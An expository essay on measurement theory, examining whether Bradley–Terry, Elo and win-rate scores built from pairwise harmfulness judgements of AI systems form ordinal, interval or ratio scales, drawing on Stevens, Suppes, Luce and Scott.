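# Which measurement scales are justified for AI safety scores built from pairwise judgements

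## How do pairwise judgements become scores, and what makes a scale ordinal, interval or ratio?

Pairwise safety scores rank AI systems by how harmful or harmless they seem when compared two at a time. A judge, who may be a paid crowdworker or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one with more of the quality in question. This choice is called a pairwise judgement. Evaluators collect hundreds or thousands of these judgements and fit a statistical model that gives each system a single score, which goes into a chart or leaderboard. The usual model was published in 1952 by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and its results are usually reported in a format taken from chess ratings.

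Pairwise judgements are practical when people have different standards for what counts as harmful. Two people who would give a response different marks out of ten may still agree on which of two responses is worse. *MemeArena* (2025), which tests how well models that handle both images and text understand harmfulness, says it compares in pairs because harmfulness is subjective.

Scores built from pairwise judgements have no obvious unit. Measurement theory, which developed across psychology, mathematics and the philosophy of science, classifies scales by which comparisons between scores are meaningful. Suppose three systems score 1,600, 1,500 and 1,400 for harmfulness. On an ordinal scale, only their order is meaningful. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps are meaningful too, so the first system is as far above the second as the second is above the third. On a ratio scale, it also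 makes sense to say that a system with double the score is twice as harmful.

### From one verdict to a fitted score

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper on training assistants from a written list of principles, gives the example of a user who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. One response recommends an app. A rewritten version calls the idea an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble. Suppose the first response came from system A and the second from system B. A judge reads the prompt and both responses, then answers a question. One question used in the paper for its AI judge begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Most judges would presumably find the app recommendation more harmful.

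That verdict carries very little information. It does not record how much worse A's response was, or whether either response was harmful in any absolute sense, and two appalling responses produce the same kind of verdict as two nearly innocent ones. What gives the method its power is repetition. The evaluator runs many prompts through every pair of systems, credits each verdict to the system that wrote the response, and counts. The share of comparisons in which judges find one system's response more harmful than the other's is the first system's win rate over the second. ("Winning" here means being worse.)

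Four imaginary systems will serve as an example. Say that judges make 900 comparisons for each pair. They find A more harmful than B in 600 of them, more harmful than C in 720 and more harmful than D in 800. The full table of win rates, with each row giving one system's rate over the others, looks like this:

| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2/3 | 4/5 | 8/9 |
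| **B** | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| **C** | 1/5 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| **D** | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 | – |

The Bradley–Terry model condenses such a table into one positive number per system, its strength $v$, by supposing that the odds of one system beating another equal the ratio of their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j}$$

Strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D reproduce the table exactly. For example, A's win rate over C is 8/(8 + 2), or 4/5. Real tables never fit exactly, if only because of chance, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

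Most publications print a logarithm of the strength instead. If $\theta$ is the natural logarithm of $v$, the same model reads

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

so that the win rate depends only on the difference between two scores. The curve that turns a difference in scores into a win rate is the link function, and this particular curve is the logistic one. The Elo score, which takes its name from the chess rating system, stretches the logarithm so that 400 points stand for odds of 10 to 1:

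$$R_i = 400 \log_{10} v_i + c, \qquad P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The constant $c$ can take any value. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) set it at 1,500 for a leaderboard of general response quality, not harm, and note that only differences on this scale are meaningful. A 100-point lead gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, or a win rate of about 64%, and a 400-point lead gives a win rate of about 91%. Doubling the strength adds 400 × log 2, or about 120 points, so each of the four systems is about 120 points from the next.

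Some evaluators skip the fit and publish each system's average win rate over its rivals. The three summaries describe the same verdicts, yet they give rather different pictures:

| System | Strength | Elo score, with D at 0 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 361 | 79% |
| B | 4 | 241 | 60% |
| C | 2 | 120 | 40% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 21% |

In strengths, the step from B up to A is four times the step from D up to C. The two steps are equal in Elo scores and in average win rates, though in average win rates the step from C to B is a little larger than either. A chart of strengths can therefore show A as far worse than the others while a chart of Elo scores shows all four evenly spaced, even if both are calculated correctly.

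The name "Elo" also refers to the original chess method, which updates both ratings after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games. If two systems start level and each beats the other once, with a commonly used step size of 32 points, the system that wins first finishes about 1.5 points below where it started and the other finishes about 1.5 points above. A Bradley–Terry fit rates them equally whichever wins first. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), a paper on ranking language models in general and not on harm, attributes the instability to the extra weight that sequential updating gives to recent comparisons, and *MemeArena* adds a Bradley–Terry fit to its Elo ratings for that reason. From here on, "Elo score" means a Bradley–Terry strength on the 400-point scale.

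### Harmlessness scores since 2022

Anthropic was already scoring its models for harmlessness in this way in 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with two models at once, recorded which response they preferred at each turn, and fitted Elo scores to the win rates. To gather training data on harm they asked workers to provoke bad behaviour and then choose the more harmful of two responses, leaving the workers to decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. The interface also let workers say how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight, so in the training data a narrow call and an outrageous gap between two responses counted the same. Their charts run in the opposite direction from the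 example above, since a higher score means a more harmless model. (Readers who check the paper's conversion formula should know that it lacks the minus sign in the exponent, and works only if one takes the difference to be the opponent's lead.)

In the *Constitutional AI* paper later that year, Bai and colleagues scored 24 snapshots of models in training, using 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness. They changed one instruction, telling workers to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. The harmlessness gap between two of the older kinds of model was then much smaller than before, which the researchers attributed to the new instruction. They note in the caption to their main chart that only differences between the scores are meaningful.

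These scores have no natural zero, since the zero point differs from chart to chart. One chart in *Constitutional AI* sets zero at the model from which a training run began. One figure in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) sets it at a canned reply, "I can't help you with that." *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) sets it at an existing product, Claude Instant 1.2. The canned reply comes closest to a natural zero, since a flat refusal does almost no harm, but it is still only a reference point, because a reply that judges like less than the refusal would score below zero.

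*Collective Constitutional AI* is also a rare early paper that reports its harmlessness scores as numbers. It compared a model trained on principles from the public with one trained on Anthropic's standard principles, using 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The public model scored 0 and the standard model 22, a difference the paper describes as barely statistically significant. Under the formula, a 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, or about 266 of the 500 comparisons. Converting scores to win rates is a good habit because "22 points more harmless" sounds like a larger difference than it is.

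*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares harmful outputs from 23 leading language models using win rates, without fitting strengths. For each model and category of harm, GPT-4o-mini judged ten outputs against those of three opponent models, presented in random order, and selected the more harmful. The overall score is the equally weighted average of the win rate and the score from an automated grader that rates each output on its own between 0 and 1. Across models, it ranges from about 0.40 to 0.70.

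It is hard to recover the verdicts from that average. The model GLM-5.1 scores 0.91 on financial scams, and since neither component can exceed 1, its win rate there must be at least 0.82. But its score of 0.47 on dehumanising content could come from any win rate from 0 to 0.94. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the two components and treat this moderate agreement as a strength, because a model has to rank high on both to count as robustly harmful. That is a fair argument for a screening rule, but it is less clear what one unit of the combined score measures.

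*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) takes a more standard approach. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to 231 comparisons, one for every pair among 22 harmful outcomes, so its scale scores harms rather than AI systems. The difference between two fitted values is the log odds that one harm is worse than the other. The paper notes that the scale has no absolute zero, because adding a constant to every value changes nothing, and it centres the values to sum to zero. The fitted values correctly predicted the direction of 96.0% of comparisons withheld from the fit. This is good evidence that the harms have a stable order, but much weaker evidence about their spacing, because any stretching or squeezing of the scale that kept the order would predict the same directions.

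Two other kinds of number are easy to confuse with safety scores built from pairwise judgements. The ratings in *MemeArena* come from pairwise judgements, but they measure how well a model understands harmful material, not how harmful the model is. Some evaluations show responses in pairs but score each one separately. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers saw two responses side by side but first rated each one independently from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). OpenAI's o3 averaged 2.46. Each point on this scale has a fixed description, which pairwise scores lack. However, averaging the ratings treats the step from "unsafe" to "borderline unsafe" as equal to the step from "borderline safe" to "safe", and reviewers may not have used the scale that way.

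### Stevens's scale types

The terms nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio come from the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, who set out these four types of scale in *Science* in 1946. They differ in which changes to the numbers leave an equally good record of the same facts. Such a change is called an admissible transformation. The fewer admissible transformations a scale has, the more information its numbers contain.

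*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives exact definitions and describes further types, of which the difference scale and the absolute scale matter for pairwise scores. The last column of the table shows what someone could say about the four example systems if each type were the right one for the numbers.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | Familiar example | What one could say about A, B, C and D |
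|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Numbers of football players | Which system is which |
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves order | Mohs hardness of minerals | A is above B, B above C, C above D |
| Interval | New unit and new zero: $x \to ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius | The gap from A to C is twice the gap from C to D |
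| Difference | New zero only: $x \to x + b$ | Elo scores, with 400 points fixed at odds of 10 to 1 | A is 120 points above B |
| Ratio | New unit only: $x \to ax$, with $a > 0$ | Mass | A has twice as much as B |
| Absolute | None | The number of people in a room | A's win rate over B is 2/3 |

Stevens's list does not include the difference scale, on which the unit is fixed and only the zero can be chosen freely. Elo scores are on this scale if the formula that links them to win rates is held fixed. Doubling every gap between scores would then change the win rates, raising A's win rate over B from 67% to 80%. If the number 400 in the formula is instead treated as a convention that can change along with the scores, the same numbers form an interval scale.

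### Representation and uniqueness

Stevens's list gives the types of scale but no method for determining which type a particular set of numbers belongs to. Suppes and Zinnes divide that task into two problems, and most later work in the field uses the same division.

The first is the representation problem. The task is to assign numbers to things so that an observed relation, such as "heavier than" or "judged more harmful than", holds between two things exactly when a chosen numerical relation, such as "greater than", holds between their numbers. Sometimes no such assignment exists. If judges consistently found A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, no three numbers could represent those judgements, because A's number would have to be greater than itself. A representation theorem gives conditions on the observations under which suitable numbers provably exist.

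The second is the uniqueness problem. If one assignment of numbers works, which others would work equally well? A uniqueness theorem settles this by specifying the admissible transformations, which determine the scale type.

In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe measuring mass with an equal-arm balance. An experimenter can see which of two objects sinks, and she can put two objects together in one pan. The numbers she assigns must reflect both observations, so a heavier object gets a larger number and a pair of objects gets the sum of their separate numbers. This is possible only if several conditions hold, many of which can be tested. For example, swapping the order in which two objects go into a pan must make no difference, and adding the same object to both sides must not change which side sinks.

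Suppose we assign a mass of 2 to a cup, 3 to a jug and 5 to the two together. Multiplying every number by ten keeps the sum correct (20 + 30 = 50), but adding 1 to every number does not (3 + 4 is not 6). Only a change of unit keeps such sums correct, so mass has a ratio scale. If the experimenter could see which of two objects is heavier but could never combine them, 2 and 3 would represent the cup and jug no better than 2 and 3,000. The scale would then be ordinal, even though the objects are the same.

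A scale can be interval or ratio even if the things it measures can't be physically added together, as weights can in a pan. Suppes and Zinnes give examples of such scales, rejecting some earlier writers' view that measuring more than order requires physical addition. In their account, a scale's type depends on which transformations relate all the numerical assignments that fit the observations, whatever those observations are.

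They also conclude that the scale type cannot be determined from the numbers alone, which matters for leaderboards. Identifying it requires the observations, the numerical relations meant to represent them, and the rule connecting the two. A column reading 361, 241, 120, 0 might be an ordinal scale, an interval scale or a list of labels, like shirt numbers.

Suppes and Zinnes call it fundamental measurement when plain observations are turned into numbers, as with a pan balance. A Bradley–Terry fit instead computes strengths from win rates, which are already numbers. They call this derived measurement and compare it to computing density from mass and volume. Unlike density, however, strengths don't always exist, because some sets of win rates can't be reproduced exactly by any strengths. In the example, the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so the model requires 4 to 1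 for A over C. If judges had found A worse than C in only two thirds of comparisons, no strengths would have reproduced the table exactly. When strengths do exist, the formula given earlier determines everything but their unit, so 80, 40, 20 and 10 would fit as well as 8, 4, 2 and 1. That makes them a ratio scale relative to this formula, although other formulas fit the same table and lead to other scale types.

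### Which statements are meaningful

A scale's type determines which claims depend on the facts rather than on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if no admissible transformation of the numbers changes whether it is true.

Their example is the weather. Suppose that the temperature reached 110 °F today and 100 °F yesterday. The ratio is 1.10, so someone might report that today was 10% hotter. In Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, and their ratio is 1.15, which would make today 15% hotter. The weather is the same, so neither percentage describes it. Ratios of differences, however, are the same in both units. If the maximum temperatures on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are 10.6 and 11.1 degrees, and the ratio is again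 0.95. Converting to Celsius subtracts 32 from every reading, which cancels in any difference, and multiplies by 5/9, which cancels in any ratio of differences.

Elo scores behave in the same way. With D at 0, A's score of 361 is one and a half times B's score of 241. If the evaluator starts the scale at 1,500 instead, the scores become 1,861 and 1,741, and A's is only 7% higher. A headline calling A "50% more harmful" based on its Elo score would therefore reflect only the evaluator's choice of zero. On both scales, A is twice as far above C as C is above D.

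A statement can be meaningful without being true or important. "D is more harmful than A" is meaningful on every scale from ordinal upwards, though judges in the example disagree with it eight times in nine. The test applies to whole statements, not to single arithmetical operations. Saying that the temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third is not meaningful, but saying that January was warmer on average than February is, even though computing an average also involves adding. People arguing later about which statistics a scale permits have sometimes overlooked this. Suppes and Zinnes concede that their test may be necessary but not sufficient.

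The test also cannot determine which of two scales better measures harmfulness. Suppose that one company makes systems A and D, another makes B and C, and a regulator wants to know whose systems are more harmful on average. The first company's average strength is 4.5 and the second's is 3, so the first company's systems are more harmful by that measure. In Elo scores, both companies average about 181, so their systems are equally harmful. Both comparisons pass the test, because changing the unit of the strengths or the zero of the Elo scores cannot change either result. To choose between them, the regulator would need a reason from outside the definition to think that strengths or their logarithms are the better measure of harmfulness.

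## What can be measured from verdicts alone, without counting how often they occur?

Win rates fall between 0 and 100% because judges disagree with one another, and the same judge may answer differently on another day. Suppose instead that one judge compares A, B, C and D as whole systems and never changes her mind. She finds A more harmful than the other three, B more harmful than C and D, and C more harmful than D. Repeating the comparisons would give no new information.

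The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit finite scores to this judge's verdicts. A's win rate over B is now 100%, but $v_A/(v_A + v_B)$ is below 1 for any positive strengths, so moving the scores further apart always improves the fit slightly. The earlier example had 120-point Elo gaps only because judges sometimes found B worse than A. This judge's verdicts still support a numerical scale, but a weaker one.

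### An order and nothing more

Two conditions, completeness and transitivity, are enough to get a scale from her verdicts. Write $a \succsim b$ when she finds $a$ at least as harmful as $b$. Completeness requires that $a \succsim b$ or $b \succsim a$ for every pair, and if both hold, the two are tied. Transitivity requires that if $a \succsim b$ and $b \succsim c$, then $a \succsim c$. Luce and Suppes call a relation with both properties a weak order.

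To turn a weak order on a finite list into numbers, give each system a score equal to the number of systems it is at least as harmful as, counting itself. A scores 4, B 3, C 2 and D 1. This always works, for the following reason. If $a \succsim b$, transitivity makes $a$ at least as harmful as everything that $b$ is at least as harmful as, so $a$'s score cannot be lower than $b$'s. If $a$ is strictly worse than $b$, then $a$ itself counts towards $a$'s score but not towards $b$'s, so $a$'s score is higher. (Infinite sets need a further condition, but no leaderboard is infinite.)

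The even spacing of the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 has no meaning. Cubing preserves their order, so 64, 27, 8 and 1 fit every verdict just as well. The gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D in the original scores, but is more than five times as large in the cubes (37 against 7). Scores of 100, 99, 98 and 1 also fit, and they make the A–B gap much smaller than the C–D gap. The judge's verdicts give no reason to prefer any of these sets of scores, so her scale is ordinal. Suppes and Zinnes prove the corresponding uniqueness theorem, that any two numerical versions of the same weak order differ only by a change that preserves order.

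A weak order is easy to check. Suppes (1972) points out in *Measurement* that the check never involves more than three things at a time, however long the list is. With 22 systems, there are 231 pairs to check for completeness and 1,540 triples to check for transitivity.

### When "no difference" does not mean "equal"

Completeness and transitivity together assume that the judge can detect every difference, however small. If she finds A tied with B and B tied with C, applying transitivity in both directions means she must also find A tied with C. Real judges could easily break this rule. For example, a judge might compare a hundred answers to a question about picking locks, each with one more practical detail than the one before. She might see no difference in harm between any two consecutive answers and still be sure that the last is more harmful than the first.

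Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave axioms for judgements of this kind, in which indifference need not carry over from one pair to the next. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified them. Write $a \succ b$ when the judge finds $a$ clearly more harmful than $b$. Her verdicts form a semiorder if three conditions hold for all $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

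- $a \succ a$ never holds.
- If $a \succ b$ and $c \succ d$, then $a \succ d$ or $c \succ b$.
- If $a \succ b$ and $b \succ c$, then $a \succ d$ or $d \succ c$.

Scott and Suppes proved that any finite semiorder has scores for which

$$a \succ b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(a) > f(b) + 1$$

so the judge notices a difference only when it exceeds a threshold, here set at 1. The conditions are easier to understand if one starts from these scores. When $a$ is clearly above $b$ and $b$ clearly above $c$, the distance from $a$ to $c$ is more than two thresholds. Nothing can then lie within one threshold of both ends, which is the last condition on the list.

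Suppose that a judge can't separate A from B or B from C but finds A clearly worse than C. Scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 fit these verdicts. The verdicts also imply that A scores above B, because A is clearly worse than C and B is not, even though the judge saw no difference when comparing A and B directly. An evaluator who recorded "no difference" as "equal" would lose that information.

The scores are still far from an interval scale, because B's score could just as well be 0.3 or 0.9. Suppes and Zinnes write that the uniqueness problem for semiorders appears to have no simple solution.

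Counting the just noticeable steps between two systems uses the threshold as a unit, which requires evidence that the steps are equal. The nineteenth-century physicist Gustav Fechner tried to measure sensation in roughly this way, and Luce and Suppes object that he treated the steps as equal without giving any evidence that they were. The constant threshold in the formula is not evidence either, because every finite semiorder has a representation with a constant threshold. The judge may be far more sensitive to differences among mild responses than among severe ones, and the formula will stretch one part of the scale to keep the threshold constant.

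Harm also comes in different kinds, and this could violate the semiorder conditions. A judge might see clear differences in harm between three sets of bomb-making instructions, but be unable to say how any of them compares with a piece of racist abuse. The abuse would then be neither clearly less harmful than the worst instructions nor clearly more harmful than the mildest, which violates the last condition. A "no difference" verdict from her would then mean that she cannot compare the two responses, not that they are close, and no threshold on a single scale can represent that.

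Forced-choice evaluations hide both problems, because a judge who sees no difference still has to pick a response. The weak preferences that Anthropic discarded in 2022 were probably the closest its crowdworkers came to a verdict of "no clear difference". Suppes doubted that theories of this kind would be used much, and in 1972 he knew of no experiment that applied them systematically.

### Judgements about gaps

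A judge who could compare gaps would provide much more information. Suppose that a regulator can afford to replace A with B or C with D, but not both, and asks the judge which replacement would remove more harm. Write $ab \succsim cd$ when she finds that $a$ exceeds $b$ in harm by at least as much as $c$ exceeds $d$. The aim is to find scores for which

$$ab \succsim cd \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(a) - f(b) \geq f(c) - f(d)$$

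Suppes and Zinnes suggest several ways to obtain such judgements. One is to find out whether someone who owns $a$ and $c$ would pay more to exchange $a$ for $b$ than to exchange $c$ for $d$. Another is to infer the order of the gaps from how often people choose one thing over another, but this relies on counting, so it can't be used with a judge who always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

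The first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971) gives the five standard conditions for such scores. A set of things whose gaps meet all five is called an algebraic difference structure. In the table, $\sim$ means that two gaps are equal.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak ordering of pairs | The relation $\succsim$ between gaps is complete and transitive |
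| Sign reversal | If $ab \succsim cd$, then $dc \succsim ba$ |
| Monotonicity | If $ab \succsim a'b'$ and $bc \succsim b'c'$, then $ac \succsim a'c'$ |
| Solvability | If $ab \succsim cd \succsim aa$, the set contains some $d'$ and $d''$ with $ad' \sim cd$ and $d''b \sim cd$ |
| Archimedean condition | A series of equal, non-zero steps that stays within fixed bounds must be finite |

If all five conditions hold, suitable scores exist and are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so they form an interval scale. Further conditions on gaps could not give a stronger scale, because replacing every score $x$ with $\alpha x + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is positive, multiplies every gap by $\alpha$ and preserves their order. The judge's comparisons of gaps therefore cannot show that A is twice as harmful as B, however many she makes.

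Weak ordering, sign reversal and monotonicity are claims about the judge that her answers can refute. Weak ordering applies the earlier two conditions to gaps, but it takes more work to check. Twenty-two systems have 231 gaps, which form 26,565 pairs. Many of these comparisons are trivial because one gap lies inside the other, but an evaluator would still need thousands of answers.

Sign reversal requires that if going from B to A adds more harm than going from D to C, then going from A back to B removes more harm than going from C back to D. A judge who pays attention mainly to the outcome of a change could violate this condition. She might find the move from B to A the bigger deterioration because A is so bad, but the move from C to D the bigger improvement because D is so good.

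Monotonicity requires that if two adjoining gaps are each larger than their counterparts in another trio of systems, the total gap is larger too. Luce and Suppes single it out as a key axiom because it makes joining gaps end to end something like physically adding rods or weights. It could fail if harm has more than one dimension. Suppose A's instructions are 3 units more dangerous than B's, B's tone is 3 units crueller than C's, and the judge combines the two differences like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. She then puts the gap from A to C at about 4.2. Three other systems differ only in danger, in two steps of 2.5, so she puts the gap between their extremes at 5. The first trio has the smaller total even though each of its steps is larger. An evaluator who found this pattern would have good reason to doubt that one number per system could represent the judge's view of the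 gaps.

Solvability differs because it is an assumption about the set of systems. When one gap is larger than another, the set must contain systems that mark off the smaller gap from each end of the larger one. Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and these are the true amounts of harm. The gap from A to B is 4 and the gap from C to D is 1, so the set would need systems at 7 and 5, and it has neither. The condition fails only because nobody has built those systems, so the failure is not evidence against the judge.

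Suppes and Zinnes use an older set of axioms with a stronger assumption of this kind, that any two things have a third exactly halfway between them. The set must then be infinite, because each half also has a midpoint. Scott and Suppes call the need for infinitely many objects an "embarrassing consequence" of the classical theories of mass. The solvability condition in the table is weaker. A finite set can meet it, but only if its members are evenly spaced. If one pair of neighbours were further apart than another, solvability would require something to lie between the more distant pair, so they would not be neighbours.

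The Archimedean condition rules out gaps that are infinitely larger than others. A judge would violate it if she held that no number of small steps in rudeness could add up to the difference between a harmless answer and a recipe for nerve gas. Many people may well hold moral views with this structure. But any finite set of systems satisfies the condition automatically, because a violation requires an infinite series of steps. Luce and Suppes describe the corresponding axiom for lengths and weights as not directly testable. An evaluator who assumes the condition is therefore making a judgement about harm that leaderboard results cannot disprove.

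### Why a short list leaves the gaps loose

If the set of systems is not rich enough, verdicts about gaps do not fix the scores up to a choice of zero and unit. Suppose the judge finds A worse than B, B worse than C, and the gap from A to B larger than the gap from B to C. Scores of (3, 1, 0), where higher is worse, fit these verdicts because the gaps are 2 and 1. Scores of (10, 1, 0) also fit, with gaps of 9 and 1. No change of zero and unit turns the first scores into the second, because any such change that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 must also keep 3 at 3. The statement "the first gap is twice the second" is true for the first scores and false for the second, so it is not meaningful.

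Suppose the evaluator puts C at 0 and A at 1. If the judge says the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from B to C, then B lies somewhere between 0 and one half. Comparing the gap from A to C with either of these gaps can't narrow that range, because the whole gap must be larger than each of its parts.

A fourth system does not help much. Suppes and Zinnes give an example that happens to use the same numbers as the strengths of A, B, C and D. They replace 8, 4, 2 and 1 with 15, 5, 2 and 1. There are six gaps among four systems, and they come in the same order both times:

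| Gap | Scores 8, 4, 2, 1 | Scores 15, 5, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C to D | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 2 | 3 |
| B to D | 3 | 4 |
| A to B | 4 | 10 |
| A to C | 6 | 13 |
| A to D | 7 | 14 |

A judge could compare every gap with every other without contradicting herself, and her verdicts might still not determine whether the step from B up to A is four times the step from D up to C or ten times. If D is set at 0 and A at 1, her verdicts allow any B below one half and any C below half of B. Her scale is stronger than an ordinal scale because it ranks the gaps, but it is not an interval scale because it does not fix their ratios. Suppes and Zinnes call it hyperordinal.

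Midpoints narrow the range of scores a system can have. Suppose the evaluator finds a system M that the judge places exactly halfway between A and D. M must score 0.5 on every scale that puts D at 0 and A at 1. A system halfway between D and M must score 0.25, and one halfway between M and A must score 0.75. Three rounds of halving give seven reference points, and comparing B with them locates its score to within an eighth of the range. Each further round halves the uncertainty, so an unlimited supply of midpoints would determine a single score for each system.

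It may be easier to write a response that is exactly halfway in harmfulness between two others than to produce a language model that is, which nobody can do on demand. For sounds, Suppes and Zinnes recommend first building a standard set of tones that the listener judges to be evenly spaced, then placing any other tone between two neighbours in the set. They compare this to weighing a chemical sample against a box of standard weights, where accuracy depends on the smallest weight in the box. A safety evaluator could try the same method with a graded series of responses, if judges agreed on the spacing.

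### What a finite set of verdicts must satisfy

An evaluator who has only a short, uneven list can drop solvability and ask only whether any scores fit the judge's comparisons of gaps. A weak order has a short checklist, but Suppes reports that he and Dana Scott proved that none exists for this question. No finite list of conditions that avoid assuming extra objects picks out exactly the finite sets for which scores exist.

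Scott found the full answer in 1964, and it takes the form of an endless family of conditions. The idea behind them is simple bookkeeping. Suppose that the judge holds that the gap from A to B is at least as large as the gap from C to D, and that the gap from B to D is larger than the gap from A to C. Add up the gaps she called larger, and then the ones she called smaller:

$$(A - B) + (B - D) = A - D, \qquad (C - D) + (A - C) = A - D$$

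The totals are equal whatever scores the systems have, so the gaps she judged larger cannot both be larger, and her two verdicts contradict each other. Scott's conditions forbid every such contradiction, however many verdicts it involves. A list of her verdicts, with repeats allowed and at least one of them strict, is inconsistent if its two sides have the same total for every possible set of scores. Scores can exist only if there are no inconsistent lists. Scott's theorem adds that if the judge has compared every pair of gaps, having no inconsistent lists is also enough to guarantee that scores exist.

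Transitivity and monotonicity rule out short lists of this kind. Judges can pass all the short tests and fail a longer one, and Suppes stresses that the conditions require checking larger and larger groups as the number of objects grows. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because an evaluator can check all the verdicts together with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities. Each verdict is treated as an inequality between unknown scores, and the method either finds scores that satisfy them all or shows that there are none. It can also find the lowest and highest score that each system could have once the ends of the scale are fixed. Publishing those ranges would be more honest than publishing a single number from within them.

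Scott's conditions guarantee that scores exist, but not that they are unique. Luce and Suppes say that the set of all scores fitting a given finite set of gap comparisons generally has no simple mathematical description. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies when comparisons between gaps do determine the scores. Equalities are essential for this, because strict inequalities alone always leave some room to change a score. With four systems, there are three gaps between neighbours, and two independent equalities, such as A–B equal to B–C and B–C equal to C–D, determine the scores except for the choice of zero and unit.

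An interval scale on a short list therefore depends on the judge saying that two gaps are equal, and semiorders give a reason to distrust that verdict. Suppose that she compares ten systems, that each step between neighbours is 5% larger than the one below it, and that she cannot notice a 5% difference. If she compares each step only with the next, she will call all nine equal, although the top one is about 48% larger than the bottom one. She could catch the mistake by comparing those two steps directly. But a theory that allowed for her limits throughout would have to combine gap comparisons with thresholds, and Luce and Suppes report that the axioms needed for a full interval scale are then very complicated.

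## When do win rates justify an interval scale, and can they settle between interval and ratio?

A difference too small for a judge to notice reliably can still affect her verdicts. If she compares two nearly equal systems on a thousand prompts and finds the first worse 530 times, the counts contain information that a verdict of "no difference" would omit. Counts also let us compare gaps without asking judges about the gaps directly. If judges find A worse than B more often than they find C worse than D, the gap between A and B may be larger.

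The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak worked out this idea for people choosing between bets in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). They built choice frequencies into the theory because people often choose differently when they face the same options again. They expected that if every such reversal were read as indifference, indifference would turn up almost everywhere. In the running example, all four systems would tie, since judges disagreed about every pair.

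### Reading a higher win rate as a larger gap

Write $P(a,b)$ for the win rate of $a$ over $b$. The aim is to find scores for which

$$P(a,b) \geq P(c,d) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(a) - f(b) \geq f(c) - f(d)$$

This formula is the same as the earlier one for judgements about gaps, except that it uses win rates instead of the judge's answers. Suppes and Zinnes call a table of win rates a monotone system if scores exist that satisfy this formula. The evaluator has to assume that a higher win rate means a larger gap, and this assumption doesn't establish that the gap is one in harm.

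The theory also requires $P(a,b)$ and $P(b,a)$ to add up to 1. Davidson and Marschak tried to ensure this by making people choose. They said that anyone who refused could be excluded, or the refusal could be counted against the theory, but all their subjects were "docile" and none refused. The order of presentation must not matter either. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, give the example of home advantage in sport, where the result depends on whose ground the teams play on. If a judge favours whichever response she reads first, the win rates will also depend on order, unless the evaluator averages over both orders.

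Win rates of exactly 0 or 100% are a more serious problem. Davidson and Marschak point out that people will always take six cents over five, and will always take a large sum over nothing. Since both win rates are 100%, the formula makes the extra cent worth as much as the large sum. The same could easily happen in safety comparisons. Judges might always rate a slightly rude refusal as worse than a polite one, and a recipe for nerve gas as worse than the same polite refusal. The formula would then score the rude refusal and the recipe as equally bad.

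Leaving such pairs out of the experiment does not help, because the theory assumes that the set contains none, whether or not they are compared. Davidson and Marschak considered limiting the formula to pairs on which verdicts vary, but they had not worked out the conditions this would require and suspected that the task was not trivial. A leaderboard that runs from very safe to very dangerous systems may therefore fall outside the theory.

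### Conditions on three systems and on four

Transitivity has two versions for win rates. Suppose that judges find $a$ worse than $b$ at least half the time, and $b$ worse than $c$ at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they also find $a$ worse than $c$ at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the win rate of $a$ over $c$ to be at least as high as both of the others:

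$$P(a,c) \geq \max\{P(a,b),\ P(b,c)\}$$

Weak transitivity is enough to rank the systems, but scores whose gaps match the win rates also require strong transitivity. Suppose that A gives instructions for picking a lock, B gives the same instructions with one useful step missing, and C produces racist abuse. Judges easily see what A adds to B, so they find A worse 95% of the time. They split evenly between B and C, and find A worse than C 52% of the time. Weak transitivity holds, but strong transitivity fails because it requires judges to find A worse than C at least 95% of the time. No scores could fit these win rates, because the even split gives B and C the same score, so A would have to be equally far above both. The 95% probably reflects how easy A and B are to compare, since the missing step hardly matters when judges compare either one with C.

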